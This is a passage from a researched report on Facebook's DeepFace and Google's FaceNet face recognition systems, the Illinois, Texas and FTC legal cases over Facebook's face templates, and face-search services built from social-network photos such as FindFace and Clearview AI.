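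Errors were still falling at 4.4 million, so Facebook had a technical reason to want more tagged photos.

### The comparison with human accuracy

Taigman and colleagues then tested DeepFace on Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW), a public collection of about 13,000 web photos of 5,749 celebrities. The software has to decide whether each of 6,000 pairs of photos shows the same person. The researchers checked by name that nobody in LFW was also in the training set.

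DeepFace was right for 97.35% of the pairs when it combined several networks and was fine-tuned on other LFW pairs. A single network with no LFW training, using only the inner product of two signatures, reached 95.92%. Alignment also made a large difference. Accuracy was 94.3% with only two-dimensional alignment and 87.9% with none.

People scored 97.53% in the comparison. They misjudged about 148 pairs, DeepFace about 159, and the best previous software about 220.

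For that human score, ten online workers judged each pair from tightly cropped faces. In the slides for a talk, *DeepFace for Unconstrained Face Recognition*, Taigman, Yang and colleagues (2014) reported that people shown the whole pictures scored 99.20%, or about 48 mistakes, less than a third of DeepFace's number. With the faces cut out and only the surroundings visible, people still scored 94.27%, so hair, clothing and background evidently helped them a great deal. DeepFace came close to human accuracy only when people saw the face alone, whereas people looking at a friend's photos see the whole scene.

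LFW is also a poor test of finding one person among many. According to the slides, a leading program from NIST's tests ranked the right person first more than 90% of the time among 1.6 million people in controlled portraits. It did so 56.7% of the time among only 4,249 people in LFW's web photos.

### Half a billion photos, and lookalikes

The same four researchers next asked whether the network would keep improving with far more data. In *Web-Scale Training for Face Identification* (2015), they reported that adding randomly chosen people to the training data eventually stopped helping. According to 2014 slides by Taigman and colleagues, the researchers tried 6 million images of 108,000 people and then 10 million images of 250,000 people, and accuracy levelled off.

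A likely reason is that most random pairs of people look quite different, so the network soon has little to learn from them. The researchers therefore searched for lookalikes. They used half a billion images to calculate 10 million boundaries, each separating one person's signatures from other people's. When two people's boundaries were similar, the two probably looked alike. The researchers gathered images of such people into a new, harder training set and trained a larger network on it.

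Facebook matched faces only against friends when it showed names to users, but not in its research. To find lookalikes among 10 million people, it compared many who had no connection on Facebook.

The researchers also found that the network handled people it had not trained on better when a narrow layer near its end forced it to describe each face in fewer numbers. The slides show that 256 numbers worked about as well as 4,096. Accuracy on LFW was still 95.87% after the researchers reduced each of the 256 numbers to a single bit. At that size, each description takes up 32 bytes, so a billion of them would fit into 32 gigabytes, less than the storage of an ordinary phone.

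### FaceNet and the triplet loss

Google's FaceNet, also from 2015, was trained on 100 to 200 million pictures of about 8 million people. Schroff and colleagues did not say where the pictures or labels came from, so FaceNet is not clear evidence that Google trained on users' tags. Its training method only requires labels that show which pictures are of the same person, so the labels don't have to include names.

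DeepFace learned by picking the right person from a fixed list. FaceNet had no list. It learned from groups of three pictures, called triplets: an anchor, a positive (another picture of the same person) and a negative (a picture of somebody else). The aim was to put the anchor closer to the positive than to the negative by at least a set margin. With *d* as the squared distance between two signatures and a margin of 0.2, the loss for one triplet is

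*L* = max(0, *d*(anchor, positive) − *d*(anchor, negative) + 0.2)

and the training program tries to reduce the total over many triplets.

In this example, each signature has only two numbers. The anchor and the positive are photos of Ana, and the negative is a photo of Ben.

- Anchor (Ana): (1, 0)
- Positive (Ana): (0.6, 0.8)
- Negative (Ben): (0.8, 0.6)

The squared distance between the two photos of Ana is 0.4² + 0.8² = 0.80. The squared distance from the anchor to Ben's photo is 0.2² + 0.6² = 0.40. The network has placed Ben's photo closer to the anchor than Ana's second photo, and the loss is 0.80 − 0.40 + 0.2 = 0.60.

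Suppose that after some training Ana's second photo gets the signature (0.8, 0.6) and Ben's gets (0.6, 0.8). The distances are now 0.40 and 0.80. The formula gives 0.40 − 0.80 + 0.2 = −0.2, so the loss is zero and this triplet no longer changes the network. If Ben's distance had been 0.50, Ana's second photo would still have been closer, but the loss would have been 0.1 because the gap between the distances was smaller than the 0.2 margin.

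The program can move a signature only by changing the network's parameters, which also shifts the signatures of all other faces. This is why training on Ana and Ben can help the software distinguish two people who weren't in the training photos.

Even a small collection, with ten photos each of ten people, yields 100 × 9 × 90 = 81,000 triplets. Most soon have a loss of zero, so Schroff and colleagues selected difficult ones during training, for much the same reason that Facebook's researchers searched for lookalikes.

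Google's FaceNet scored 99.63% on LFW, or about 22 mistakes in 6,000 pairs of photos. Increasing the training set from a few million images to tens of millions clearly improved the results, but increasing it to hundreds of millions added little.

### How later work overtook these systems

In 2014, companies with large private photo collections had an advantage in face recognition. In *Learning Face Representation from Scratch*, Yi, Lei and colleagues (2014) noted that the groups scoring 97% to 99% on the LFW benchmark had used private training sets, and concluded that "data is more important than algorithm". So they gathered about 500,000 pictures of 10,000 people from the internet for other researchers to use.

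Public collections grew quickly after that. *Level Playing Field for Million Scale Face Recognition* (2017) drew on 40 million faces from 130,154 accounts on the photo site Flickr. Those faces had no labels, so the researchers had to work out which ones showed the same person, which Facebook's users had done for Facebook by tagging photos. *WebFace260M* (2022) provided a benchmark for training on millions of faces.

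The old test, LFW, also became too easy. *The MegaFace Benchmark* (2016) noted near-perfect results on it and asked whether face recognition was solved. It introduced a harder test, in which software had to find the right person among up to a million others. The best algorithms in NIST's tests now handle galleries of 12 million.

These advances have made some earlier reassurances out of date. In January 2015, Bohannon wrote in *Unmasked* that a computer could not yet search the internet and find someone in random, uncaptioned photos. PimEyes now sells the public a service that does much the same thing.

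### What remained after Facebook deleted the templates

After training, DeepFace's researchers set aside the layer that scored each of the 4,030 people and used the 4,096 numbers from the layer before it as the signature. The network can compute those numbers for any face, and its LFW score was measured entirely on people outside its training set. If Facebook deletes Maya's template, the software can't name her, but it can still compute a signature from her next photo. One new labelled picture would be enough to enrol her again.

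In November 2021, Facebook promised to delete its face templates, but not DeepFace, its face recognition network. According to a New York Times report quoted in Techdirt's *Surprising, But Important*, the company planned to keep DeepFace and had not ruled out face recognition in future products. JURIST's *Facebook shuts down facial recognition program following $650M settlement* also reported that Facebook would keep the software.

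In Northeastern University's *Facebook isn’t shutting down its facial recognition system after all*, the law professor Ari Waldman called this misdirection: "They’re deleting the face scans but keeping the algorithmic tool". Techdirt thought such cynicism was misplaced, because Facebook faced little pressure over face recognition and could have kept the feature running.

Waldman was right about the technology. In 2014, DeepFace took about a third of a second per image on one processor core. At that speed, 10,000 cores could process one tagged photo for each of a billion users in just over nine hours. So as long as the tagged photos stayed on the site, the deletion was more a legal and political barrier to starting again than a technical one.

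Deleting DeepFace would have done little to change this, however, because the original network took three days to train. Facebook could have trained a newer one from public data or from the same tagged photos, which were harder to replace than the software.

The FTC could have demanded more of Facebook in its 2019 order. According to EPIC, the order required the company to delete some face data and get express consent in future, but let it keep using face recognition. In a settlement announced in January 2021, the FTC required Everalbum, the maker of a photo storage app, to delete the face recognition models it had developed with its users' pictures.

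### Whether consent to tagging covered training

Someone who tags a friend in a photo agrees to link the picture to the friend's account, and a friend who leaves the tag in place accepts that link. Neither act seems to imply that they also agree to help build face recognition software.

The Texas Attorney General alleged that Facebook never told users about this second purpose, and that its software improved each time someone confirmed or corrected a suggested name. Texas also alleged that from July 2014 Facebook secretly ran Instagram photos through face recognition, partly for training, although Instagram had promised in its policy to tell users first. According to Haynes Boone's *Texas AG's Settlement of Facial Recognition Suit Is One More Signal*, the case settled, so no court ruled on whether these allegations were true.

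One piece of evidence on the other side comes from the slides by Taigman and colleagues, which describe DeepFace's 4.4 million training photos as "blindly sampled" and add "permission granted" in brackets. The slides do not identify who gave permission. It may have been the 4,030 people, or someone at Facebook who approved the use of the data. There is no such note beside the half-billion images used in the later research.

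Facebook could also argue that training does little to any one person. The finished network contains no list of names, and leaving out one of the 4,030 people would hardly change it. For the same reason, a person who objects has almost no influence over the result. Untagging a photo removes it from a template, but removing its influence from a trained network generally means training again without it. The network mainly affects other people, whose faces it can analyse whether or not they ever used Facebook.

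The FTC staff's 2012 guidance called for companies to get express consent to use pictures in a materially different way from what they had promised. If Facebook had presented tags only as a way to share and find photos, training a general recognition system on the tagged photos would seem to require such consent under that guidance.

Facebook could have asked for permission more easily for training than for tag suggestions. It argued in the Illinois litigation that it could not notify everyone before analysing their faces, which is a fair point about strangers in the background of a new photo. In a training set built from tags, each face is already linked to an account, so Facebook knew whom to ask. If 1% of its 1.19 billion users in 2013 had agreed, it would have had almost 12 million people, more than the 10 million in its 2015 research. But the volunteers might have differed from other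 users in age or background, and a network trained only on them could have made more mistakes with everyone else.

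## Lawsuits over face templates in Illinois and Texas

When Facebook launched Tag Suggestions in 2010, Illinois and Texas already had laws that required companies to get people's consent before capturing the geometry of their faces. Illinois residents can sue under their state's law, while in Texas only the attorney general can. Facebook eventually agreed to pay just over $2 billion to settle the two main cases before trial.

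### What BIPA requires

Ferrero recounts in *Clarifying Biometric Privacy Rights* (2025) that the Illinois legislature passed BIPA unanimously in 2008, with no debate and little press coverage. The legislators noted that large companies had chosen Chicago to test biometric payments. They worried that a person can replace a stolen social security number but not a stolen fingerprint or face.

Before a company collects a biometric identifier, it must do three things:

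- tell the person in writing that it is collecting or storing the identifier
- tell the person in writing why, and for how long
- get the person's written release.

The company must also publish a schedule for destroying the data. It must destroy the data once it has served its purpose or within three years of the person's last contact with the company, whichever comes first.

BIPA defines a biometric identifier as a retina or iris scan, a fingerprint, a voiceprint, or a "scan of hand or face geometry". The law excludes photographs. Facebook argued that this exclusion also covered anything computed from a photograph, but Judge Donato rejected that reading, as had judges in three other cases.

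Any person "aggrieved" by a violation may sue. A negligent company owes $1,000, and one that acted intentionally or recklessly owes $5,000. If the person's actual losses are higher, the company owes those instead. People can claim the fixed sums without proving any loss.

For years nobody used BIPA. In 2015, a federal judge in Illinois knew of no court that had interpreted it. Since 2018, according to Ferrero, people have filed several thousand lawsuits under it.

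### Who could join the case against Facebook

Carlo Licata, Adam Pezen and Nimesh Patel, three Illinois residents who had joined Facebook between 2005 and 2009, sued the company in 2015. Their cases moved to California, where Donato combined them. Facebook argued that its user agreement required California law, which would have ended the BIPA claims. After a hearing, Donato applied Illinois law.

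The three users first asked to represent every Illinois user whose face appeared in a photo uploaded from the state. Donato refused in an April 2018 order, reprinted with Ikuta's opinion, because Facebook had no reliable record of whose faces the software had processed. He instead approved a class of Facebook users in Illinois for whom the company had created and stored a template after 7 June 2011. He treated that date as the launch of Tag Suggestions, although the US rollout had begun months earlier.

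Defining the class by face templates made the case manageable because Facebook stored the templates and could look up who had one. This definition left out people without accounts and users who had opted out from the start, even though the software had computed signatures for many of them.

### Whether making a template harms anyone

Federal courts hear a case only if the person suing has suffered a concrete injury. Facebook argued that the Illinois users had suffered none. They had not lost jobs over their face templates or even reported anxiety, so Facebook considered their complaint purely procedural.

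Donato disagreed in February 2018 and said the case differed from two earlier BIPA cases. In one, customers placed a finger on a scanner to rent a locker. In the other, players of a basketball video game clicked past a notice and then scanned their own faces for about 15 minutes to create a character. The people in both cases knew what the company was collecting and could have refused. The Facebook users alleged that they had received no notice and had no chance to refuse.

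Facebook appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California. In August 2019, Judge Ikuta considered whether BIPA protected a real interest or only a procedure, and whether the alleged violation had harmed that interest or put it at risk.

On the first question, Ikuta compared the users' claim with the privacy claims that American courts have recognised for more than a century. She then considered how a template could be used. Facebook could use it to find a person in any of the hundreds of millions of photos uploaded each day, and to work out where that person had been and with whom. With further advances, someone could probably use it to identify the person in a surveillance photo, and perhaps to unlock their phone.

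On the second question, Ikuta reasoned that BIPA protects a person's right not to have biometric data collected and used without consent, so creating a template without consent violates that right even if nothing else happens. Ikuta contrasted this with a case about a parking garage that printed a card's expiry date on a receipt. The law in that case was meant to keep card details from thieves, and only the customer had seen the receipt.

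Ikuta's examples describe what Facebook could have done. To suggest tags, the company matched faces only among friends. The phone example is the weakest, since a template from one company's network would not normally work in another company's system. But Facebook had already found new uses for its templates in 2017, so it was reasonable to consider uses beyond tag suggestions. A federal court in Illinois had taken the opposite view of injury when it dismissed the Google Photos case in December 2018.

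The Illinois Supreme Court rejected a related argument in 2019, holding in *Rosenbach v. Six Flags* that a violation of BIPA is enough to make someone "aggrieved", without any further loss. A mother had sued the amusement park for taking her son's thumbprint for a season pass.

Facebook also objected that none of its nine data centres was in Illinois. Ikuta thought the legislators had probably meant to protect people in Illinois even if a company did some of the work elsewhere, but left the trial court to settle the question for the whole class. The appeals court allowed the users to take their case to trial together but did not decide whether Facebook had broken the law. The US Supreme Court declined to hear Facebook's appeal.

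### The $650 million settlement

Facebook estimated that the class had about 6.9 million members. At $1,000 each, damages would have come to $6.9 billion, and at $5,000 each to $34.5 billion.

In January 2020, Facebook agreed to pay $550 million to settle the Illinois lawsuit. Judge Donato refused to approve the deal, partly because the amount was far below the damages the statute allows and partly because the deal did not seem to require Facebook to change much. Facebook added $100 million, and the Northern District of California approved the revised $650 million settlement in February 2021.

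| Item | Figure |
|---|---|
| Settlement fund | $650 million |
| Estimated class | 6.9 million people |
| Claims filed on time | 1,571,608 (about 22%) |
| Payment per claimant | At least $345 |
| People who left the settlement | 109 |
| Objections | 3 |

Courthouse News (2021) reported that the users' lawyers received $97.5 million in fees, less than the $110 million they had requested, and $915,500 in costs. The remainder comes to about $351 per claimant before administrative costs and taxes. If everyone in the class had filed a claim, the figure would have been about $80.

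The claims rate was high partly because of the design of the claim form. At Donato's suggestion, the lawyers consulted a behavioural economist, Dan Ariely, who advised them that people generally prefer to do nothing. The lawyers and Facebook then changed the website so that visitors who tried to leave without claiming had to click a button acknowledging that their share would go to others. Facebook's opt-out default had relied on the same preference for doing nothing to keep people enrolled.

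Two of the objectors said the users should have held out for more. Donato replied that a jury could have rejected the claim by finding that the servers' location put the processing outside BIPA, that the software did not scan face geometry, that users had consented, or that Facebook believed in good faith that it was obeying the law. These risks were real, but the users had a good answer to at least one. In its 2018 order on whether the case needed a trial, the Northern District of California noted internal emails suggesting that Facebook understood it was collecting what is "normally referred to as biometric data".

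Facebook also promised to turn off face recognition for users who had not actively agreed to it. A product manager testified that the change would be "global". Facebook would delete class members' existing face templates unless those members gave express consent after a separate explanation.

This promise went further than the change of September 2019, which had left face recognition on for people who already had the new setting. If Facebook applied the promise to existing users everywhere, fewer of the people it still recognised in 2021 would have been users who had never made a choice. The order is clearer about Illinois, because its deletion rules cover only class members.

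### Zellmer and the faces of non-users

Clayton Zellmer, who had no Facebook account but appeared in photos his friends had uploaded, could not join this class because Facebook had no template of his face. His own lawsuit was about whether Facebook needed his consent to compute a signature.

Donato ruled against Zellmer in 2022, reasoning that Facebook could not get consent from every stranger who appeared in a photo. Nelson rejected that reasoning on appeal in June 2024. BIPA forbids companies to collect "a person's or a customer's" biometric data without consent, and since it lists persons separately from customers, it also protects people who are not customers. Nelson added that Illinois courts apply clear wording even when the results are harsh or absurd.

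Zellmer still lost, because Nelson held that a face signature is not a biometric identifier. Nelson began with the ordinary meaning of "identifier", something that identifies. Everything on BIPA's list, such as a fingerprint or an iris scan, is unique to one person and can identify that person. Nelson concluded that a scan of face geometry counts only if it can also identify a person.

Nelson argued that a word's ordinary meaning can narrow its legal definition, citing a case in which a woman spread chemicals on a rival's door knob to give her a rash. The US Supreme Court refused to treat this as the use of a chemical weapon, although the statute's definition seemed to cover it.

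Nelson then turned to the evidence. Gary McCoy, a Facebook product manager, had declared that nobody could work backwards from a signature to a person and that Facebook stored no signatures. Zellmer answered with three facts:

- **Age and gender.** A signature could be used to predict both. Nelson replied that neither is enough to identify anyone.
- **A "recognizable indicator".** Facebook's software marked some faces with this label. Nelson found that it showed only that a picture contained a face.
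- **Coordinates.** The data included the position of the face in the photo, from which Facebook could calculate its size. Nelson found that this did not reveal whose face it was.

Nelson also noted that Zellmer had "erroneously matched to a woman", as an example of how gender predictions can be wrong. If this means that the software matched Zellmer's signature with a particular woman's template, then a non-user's signature could produce a name, though the wrong one.

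This reasoning is weak where it assumes that a face signature cannot identify anyone. A fingerprint cannot identify a person whose prints are in no database either, yet BIPA covers fingerprints whether or not the company has a matching print. Nelson wrote that the listed items can identify a person "in the proper context", and a signature can do the same once a company has a template of that person.

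The ruling is easier to defend on the narrower ground that Facebook deleted Zellmer's signature within a fraction of a second and had nothing left to match, whereas a company that stores a fingerprint can match it later. But this defense relies on the deletion to protect Zellmer, and Nelson expressly declined to decide whether creating a signature and deleting it almost at once counts as collecting it.

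Nelson also treated practical consequences inconsistently. He first dismissed Donato's concern about the burden on Facebook, but later favoured the narrow meaning of "identifier" partly because Meta would not have to abandon key services.

The reasoning seems to apply to Facebook users who had switched face recognition off, since they had no templates either. A company would then need consent to enrol someone, but not to analyse the face of a person who had refused. The European data protection authorities had accepted much the same arrangement in 2012, but only if the company deleted the data when it found no match.

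The law professor Eric Goldman raised a different objection in *Facebook Defeats BIPA Face-Scanning Lawsuit* (2024). He wrote that the court had sidestepped whether Illinois may regulate biometric data worldwide, given the constitutional limits on state laws that affect interstate commerce and speech. Donato had rejected the commerce argument in the users' case, partly because Facebook could apparently turn features on and off easily for individual states.

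### Two accounts of face geometry

The two Ninth Circuit opinions describe the same feature differently. Ikuta wrote that the software extracts geometric data points, such as the distance between the eyes, nose and ears, to create a signature, while Nelson wrote that signatures cannot reveal any geometric information about a face.

This is partly because the cases had reached different stages. Ikuta had to decide whether the users' allegations, if true, described an injury, so the opinion could rely on their complaint, which mentioned the same distances as Facebook's 2012 help page. Nelson ruled after both sides had exchanged evidence and relied on McCoy's declaration.

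Nelson's account therefore has more evidence behind it, but no jury tested it. In the users' case, Donato had left the experts' disagreement about facial features to a jury, but the parties settled first. Zellmer relied on three facts, none of which came from an analysis of the source code like the one by the users' expert, so the ruling shows what Zellmer failed to prove about the software.

Donato had also doubted that the distances mattered. In ordinary use, to "scan" something is to examine it, and "geometry" can simply mean an arrangement of parts. On that reading, software could scan face geometry without measuring the distance between someone's eyes.

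The disagreement over geometry did not decide Zellmer's appeal. Even if a signature contained such measurements, Nelson would still have asked whether it could identify someone. The two rulings are compatible on the main legal point because the users in *Patel*, unlike Zellmer, had templates.

### Later rulings and lower damages

Williams pointed out in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Could Lower BIPA Risk but Threat Remains* that the Ninth Circuit's reading of BIPA does not bind Illinois courts. An Illinois court could still hold that a face signature is a biometric identifier.

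Four days before Nelson's ruling, a federal judge in Illinois had read "identifier" similarly in *Martell v. X Corp.*, a case about software that turned images into strings of numbers called hashes to detect nudity. According to Inside Privacy's *Illinois Federal Court Dismisses BIPA Suit Against X*, the judge dismissed the claim because the plaintiff had not alleged that the hashes identified anyone. The decision supports Nelson's view that an identifier must identify someone, but it does little to settle whether a face signature does, because engineers design signatures to tell people apart.

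Illinois has since limited how much people can claim. In 2023, the state's supreme court ruled in a case against the restaurant chain White Castle that a company violated BIPA every time it scanned the same person. In August 2024, the legislature amended the law so that repeatedly collecting the same identifier from the same person by the same method counts as one violation.

Facebook users had an average of 53 tagged photos each in early 2011. For a company that negligently collected an Illinois user's face geometry from that many photos, damages would be $53,000 if counted per scan and $1,000 if counted per person.

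On 1 April 2026, the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Illinois, held in *Clay v. Union Pacific* that the limit also applies to cases already pending when the legislature passed it. Hutchinson, in *BIPA Amendment Precluding Per-Scan Recovery Held Retroactive*, describes the ruling as a prediction of what the Illinois Supreme Court would decide, and that court could still disagree.

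### The FTC's case and order

The federal case against Facebook in July 2019 was based on alleged deception. The Justice Department (2019) listed six counts, most of them about app developers' access to users' data. The fifth alleged that Facebook had misled 60 million users about their default face recognition setting.

This complaint was narrower than the one in Illinois. If Facebook had described its default accurately, it would have had a good defense to the fifth count, but it would still have needed written releases under BIPA. The $5 billion penalty covered the whole case, so it doesn't show how much the government thought the face recognition count was worth.

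According to World Privacy Forum, the accompanying order did require Facebook to get users' opt-in consent before using or sharing their templates in ways that went beyond what it had previously told them. The organisation said it had not seen the FTC impose such requirements before. FTC staff had recommended much the same thing to all companies in 2012, but only as voluntary advice.

### Texas v. Meta

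Texas passed its own law, the Capture or Use of Biometric Identifier Act, in 2009. It forbids companies to capture a biometric identifier for a commercial purpose without informing the person and getting consent, and allows penalties of up to $25,000 per violation. The state filed its first lawsuit under the act in February 2022, against Meta, three months after the company announced the end of Tag Suggestions.

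The lawsuit covered Texans with and without Facebook accounts (New Hampshire Public Radio, 2022). Texas alleged that Facebook had captured their data without consent, shared it with others and failed to destroy it in time. The state also said Facebook avoided the word "biometric" because it would "scare people off" (Fortune, 2022).

The Texas Attorney General said in a press release that Facebook had run face recognition on "virtually every face" in uploaded photos and captured records of facial geometry. "Virtually every face" is probably an exaggeration if it refers to face signatures, because Facebook estimated in the Illinois case that about a quarter of faces never received one.

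Texas and Meta settled shortly before a trial scheduled for June 2024, according to Aguilar (2024), and announced the terms on 30 July. Meta agreed to pay $1.4 billion over five years. That equals the maximum penalty of $25,000 for each of 56,000 violations, although the state said Meta had captured the data of millions of people.

The money from the Texas settlement goes to the state and its lawyers, not to the people whose faces Facebook analysed. Swift (2024), in *Meta's $1.4 billion settlement with Texas includes biometric safe harbor*, reported that up to $225 million of the first $500 million was for outside lawyers and the rest was for the state's general fund. Illinois users who filled in a short form each received at least $345, while Texas users received nothing directly. But the Texas case included non-users, whom the Illinois settlement left out.

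Meta had already ended Tag Suggestions when the attorney general said the settlement would stop the company's practice of capturing Texans' biometric data. The agreement also gives Meta a way to avoid similar lawsuits. Meta can tell Texas about a planned use of biometric data, and the state has 30 days to respond. If Texas approves or raises no objection, it generally cannot sue over that use later, unless circumstances change materially or Meta misled it. Swift noted that this process could cover training AI systems on Texans' biometric data.

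Texas must notify Meta and allow 60 days for talks before it sues, even over uses that Meta does not disclose. Hendrix (2024), in *Meta Settles Texas Biometric Data Lawsuit for $1.4 Billion*, concluded that Meta was unlikely to face such a lawsuit from the state again. The arrangement might give Texas earlier warning of new uses, but it also lets the state waive its right to sue without asking the people whose data are involved.

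### Did the lawsuits change Facebook's practice?

The order of events suggests that legal pressure mattered more than users' choices.

| Date | Event | Change to face recognition |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Illinois users sue | None; it stays on by default |
| December 2017 | Facebook announces new uses of templates | Users who had never changed the setting get them |
| 24 July 2019 | Government files the FTC case and settlement | Opt-in consent required for undisclosed uses |
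| 8 August 2019 | Ninth Circuit rules in *Patel* | None required |
| 3 September 2019 | Facebook changes the default | Off for new users and for those who ignore the notice |
| 2020 | Facebook revises the Illinois settlement | Off for users who have not agreed; templates of class members deleted |
| November 2021 | Facebook announces the shutdown | Tag suggestions end |
| July 2024 | Texas settles | None; the feature has already gone |

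A Facebook spokesperson gave The Washington Times (2019) a different explanation for the change of default, calling it the last phase of a "long-planned deprecation of the Tag Suggestions setting". But replacing the setting did not require a new default. When Facebook replaced it for other users in early 2018, it left face recognition on for those who ignored the notice.

The FTC order is the most likely reason for the change. It came 41 days earlier and required opt-in consent for uses that Facebook had not properly disclosed. The users still on the old setting were the ones Facebook had allegedly misled. The *Patel* ruling, 26 days before the change, probably added to the pressure, but Facebook has published nothing that would separate the effects of the two.

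The Illinois settlement is a more likely cause of the later steps, because Facebook agreed to them in writing after Donato rejected a weaker deal. But Illinois law did not require a worldwide change, and Facebook could have switched the feature off in Illinois alone. It may have found a single rule simpler, especially since it already had to ask for consent in Europe. The Texas lawsuit came too late to explain any of these changes.

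Users had been able to opt out since 2010, but the default stayed in place for everyone who did not. Facebook has not published how many opted out. The 1.57 million Illinois claims do not measure opposition to face recognition, because people who liked tag suggestions could also claim $345. Users had more influence by suing than by opting out, because three plaintiffs could represent 6.9 million people.

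The sums Facebook paid were small for a company of its size. Its 2018 revenue was $55.8 billion, so the Illinois settlement cost about four days' revenue and the FTC penalty about a month's. Losing at trial in Illinois could have cost it $6.9 billion to $34.5 billion. The 2024 amendment would not have reduced those figures, because they already count each person only once.

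## Face search built from social-network photos

Facebook suggested names only to friends, but it made every user's name and main profile photo public. An outsider with face recognition software could download those photos and build a gallery without Facebook's templates. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University had done this on a small scale by 2011, and several companies have since done it on a very large scale.

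### The Carnegie Mellon experiments

Alessandro Acquisti, who warned the Senate in 2012 that the restriction to friends might not last, had already tested how easily an outsider could identify strangers. He first presented this work in the summer of 2011, according to his written testimony (Acquisti, 2012). *Face Recognition and Privacy in the Age of Augmented Reality* (Acquisti, Gross and Stutzman, 2014) gives the full account of three experiments, all of which used PittPatt, the program that Google bought in July 2011.

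The first experiment tried to identify members of a dating site who used pseudonyms. The researchers chose one North American city and used a search engine to find 277,978 Facebook profiles that probably belonged to people there, without logging in to Facebook. PittPatt found 110,984 faces in the main profile photos, and the researchers compared these with the photos of 4,959 dating profiles from the same city. This took more than 500 million comparisons and about 15 hours on four rented processor cores.

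The dating site's members had hidden their names, so the researchers could not check the matches against real identities. Instead, they asked at least five people to judge the best match for each profile. At least two-thirds of the judges thought the two photos definitely or probably showed the same person for 369 of the 5,818 dating profiles in the city (6.3%). A simple majority thought so for 610 (10.5%).

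These figures are rough. At a false match rate of one in a million, 500 million comparisons would produce about 500 false matches, so the judges probably saw many lookalikes, and the judges often disagreed. On the other hand, the researchers used only one Facebook photo per profile and considered only the highest-scoring match. Many of the dating site's members may not have been in the gallery.

In the second experiment, the researchers stopped people in the foyer of a college building, took three webcam pictures of each and asked them to fill in a survey. Meanwhile, PittPatt compared the pictures with photos from 27,371 profiles in the college's Facebook network. Of the 93 participants, 29 (31%) had a match that all three independent graders accepted. In a live version with a smaller gallery, a third of participants recognised themselves among the suggested photos. The software took about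 three seconds per person.

This search was much easier than one among all of Facebook's users. Up to about 89% of the participants belonged to the college network, and participants had sat still and faced the camera. But about 14% of the profiles supplied 91% of the gallery's images, and most of the others had only one picture.

The survey showed that participants knew little about their own exposure. Almost half believed they had not made their main profile photo available to everyone, although Facebook had made all such photos public in 2009. One man told the researchers that his privacy settings would keep them from finding him, but they found him in a photo on a friend's profile.

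In the third experiment, the researchers tested what else they could learn from a face. They used the matched Facebook profiles to infer the interests of the 29 people they had identified, and combined birth dates and places with public records to predict the first five digits of their Social Security numbers. Eighteen of the 29 agreed to check the results. On average, the researchers got 3.72 of five interests right. They predicted the five digits correctly for three people within two attempts and for five people within four. Random guessing would succeed within two attempts about three times in 100,000.

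If the 11 people who did not reply were like the 18 who did, the whole process from face to digits worked for about 9% of the people photographed in the foyer, an estimate based on only five successes. The United States has also assigned new Social Security numbers at random since 2011, so the method does not work for people who received theirs later. The more lasting result is that a face match leads to other records, because the name leads to a profile and the profile supplies details for further searches.

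Acquisti and colleagues listed several obstacles to face search on a larger scale, including websites' terms of service, the cost of computing and the rise in false matches as a gallery grows. They expected all of these obstacles to weaken over time and thought searching for a face might become as ordinary as searching for a name.

### FindFace and VKontakte

FindFace offered such a search to the public five years after the first presentation. The Russian company NTechLab launched it in February 2016 and linked it to VKontakte, the country's largest social network (Sanders, 2016, *'Your face Is big data'*). Biometric Update's *Powerful facial recognition algorithm used in Russian dating app* reported that VKontakte had more than 200 million users and that NTechLab marketed FindFace as a dating app.

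Anyone could submit a photo to FindFace. If it found a match, it showed that person's VKontakte profile and those of ten people who looked similar, according to SiliconANGLE's *Face recognition app FindFace may be the ultimate stalker tool* (2016). The developers claimed 70% accuracy. FindFace had 500,000 users and almost 3 million searches in its first two months, according to The Independent's *FindFace app which uses facial recognition to identify strangers on social media*. If the developers' figure held for all those searches, about 900,000 ended with the wrong name or none. The ten lookalikes were also real people with named profiles, and the user had to decide which face was the right one.

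Egor Tsvetkov, a 21-year-old photographer, tried FindFace on passengers he had photographed on the St Petersburg metro without asking them, according to Global Voices. Biometric Update's *Facial recognition app being used to harass Russian adult film actresses* reported that he found 60% to 70% of those aged 18 to 35. This is one user's own estimate for an age group that was probably well represented on VKontakte. The rate is still about twice that of the campus experiment, even though the gallery was far larger and the people had not posed.

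That April, members of an online forum used FindFace to identify women who had appeared in pornography. The women had kept their names out of the films, but FindFace could match their faces to their ordinary profile photos. Forum members shared copies of the women's profiles and repeatedly messaged their families. A founder of FindFace replied that the company was "making every effort" to protect VKontakte's users from malicious acts.

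Police had also used FindFace to look for missing people. In *The end of privacy*, Turovsky (2016) reported that Moscow officials and law enforcement agencies wanted to adopt the underlying technology. NTechLab presented a business version that let customers upload up to a billion of their own photos. The company closed the public app in 2018 but kept selling its software to businesses and governments.

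### Clearview AI

Clearview AI, an American company, uses software to download faces from publicly accessible pages on many websites, which have included YouTube, Instagram and Facebook, according to Torkin Manes' *Clearview AI Inc. v. British Columbia (Information and Privacy Commissioner)*. National Law Review also lists news sites and the payment app Venmo.

The gallery has grown quickly. Clearview claimed more than 3 billion images when Privacy International's *Challenge against Clearview AI in Europe* began in May 2021. By September 2024, it claimed more than 50 billion on its website (Fortune, 2024), and the most recent figure is more than 60 billion. These are totals of images, not people. Sixty billion images would be more than seven for everyone alive, but some people appear in hundreds of pictures and others in none.

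A search returns pictures that may show the same person, with a link to the page where each one appeared. Judge Hamilton (2026), in *In re: Clearview AI, Inc. Consumer Privacy Litigation*, noted that the results can reveal someone's relationships, politics and religion as well as their name, depending on the linked pages. Clearview does not need a name for every face in its gallery, because if one linked page names the person, the searcher can use that name to interpret the other results.

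Clearview is now testing a tool that goes beyond face matching. Lacsina reported in September 2026, in *This AI can search the web and piece together your life*, that it could expand a face match into a list of possible addresses, employers, aliases, associates and social media accounts. Acquisti and colleagues had built a similar chain of steps for their third experiment. If the face match is wrong, each added step can spread the error by attaching a stranger's details, such as their address and employer, to the person in the photo.

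At first, Clearview also sold searches to private companies, including the department store Macy's, that wanted to identify people in surveillance footage. People who sued Clearview said it gave access to political allies, including members of Congress. Its American customers are now federal and state agencies and their contractors.

Clearview's customers use it for very different purposes. The Bureau of Indian Affairs, a federal agency, sought six accounts for missing-person investigations, according to Kimery (2026) in *Clearview AI operational at BIA months before new facial recognition procurement*. Pipitone reported in *BNA Police Have Used Clearview AI Facial Recognition Since 2020* that police at Nashville's airport have used it since May 2020. US immigration enforcement is another customer. The trial court in the case before Hamilton noted that Clearview had helped solve crimes and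 clear wrongly accused people.

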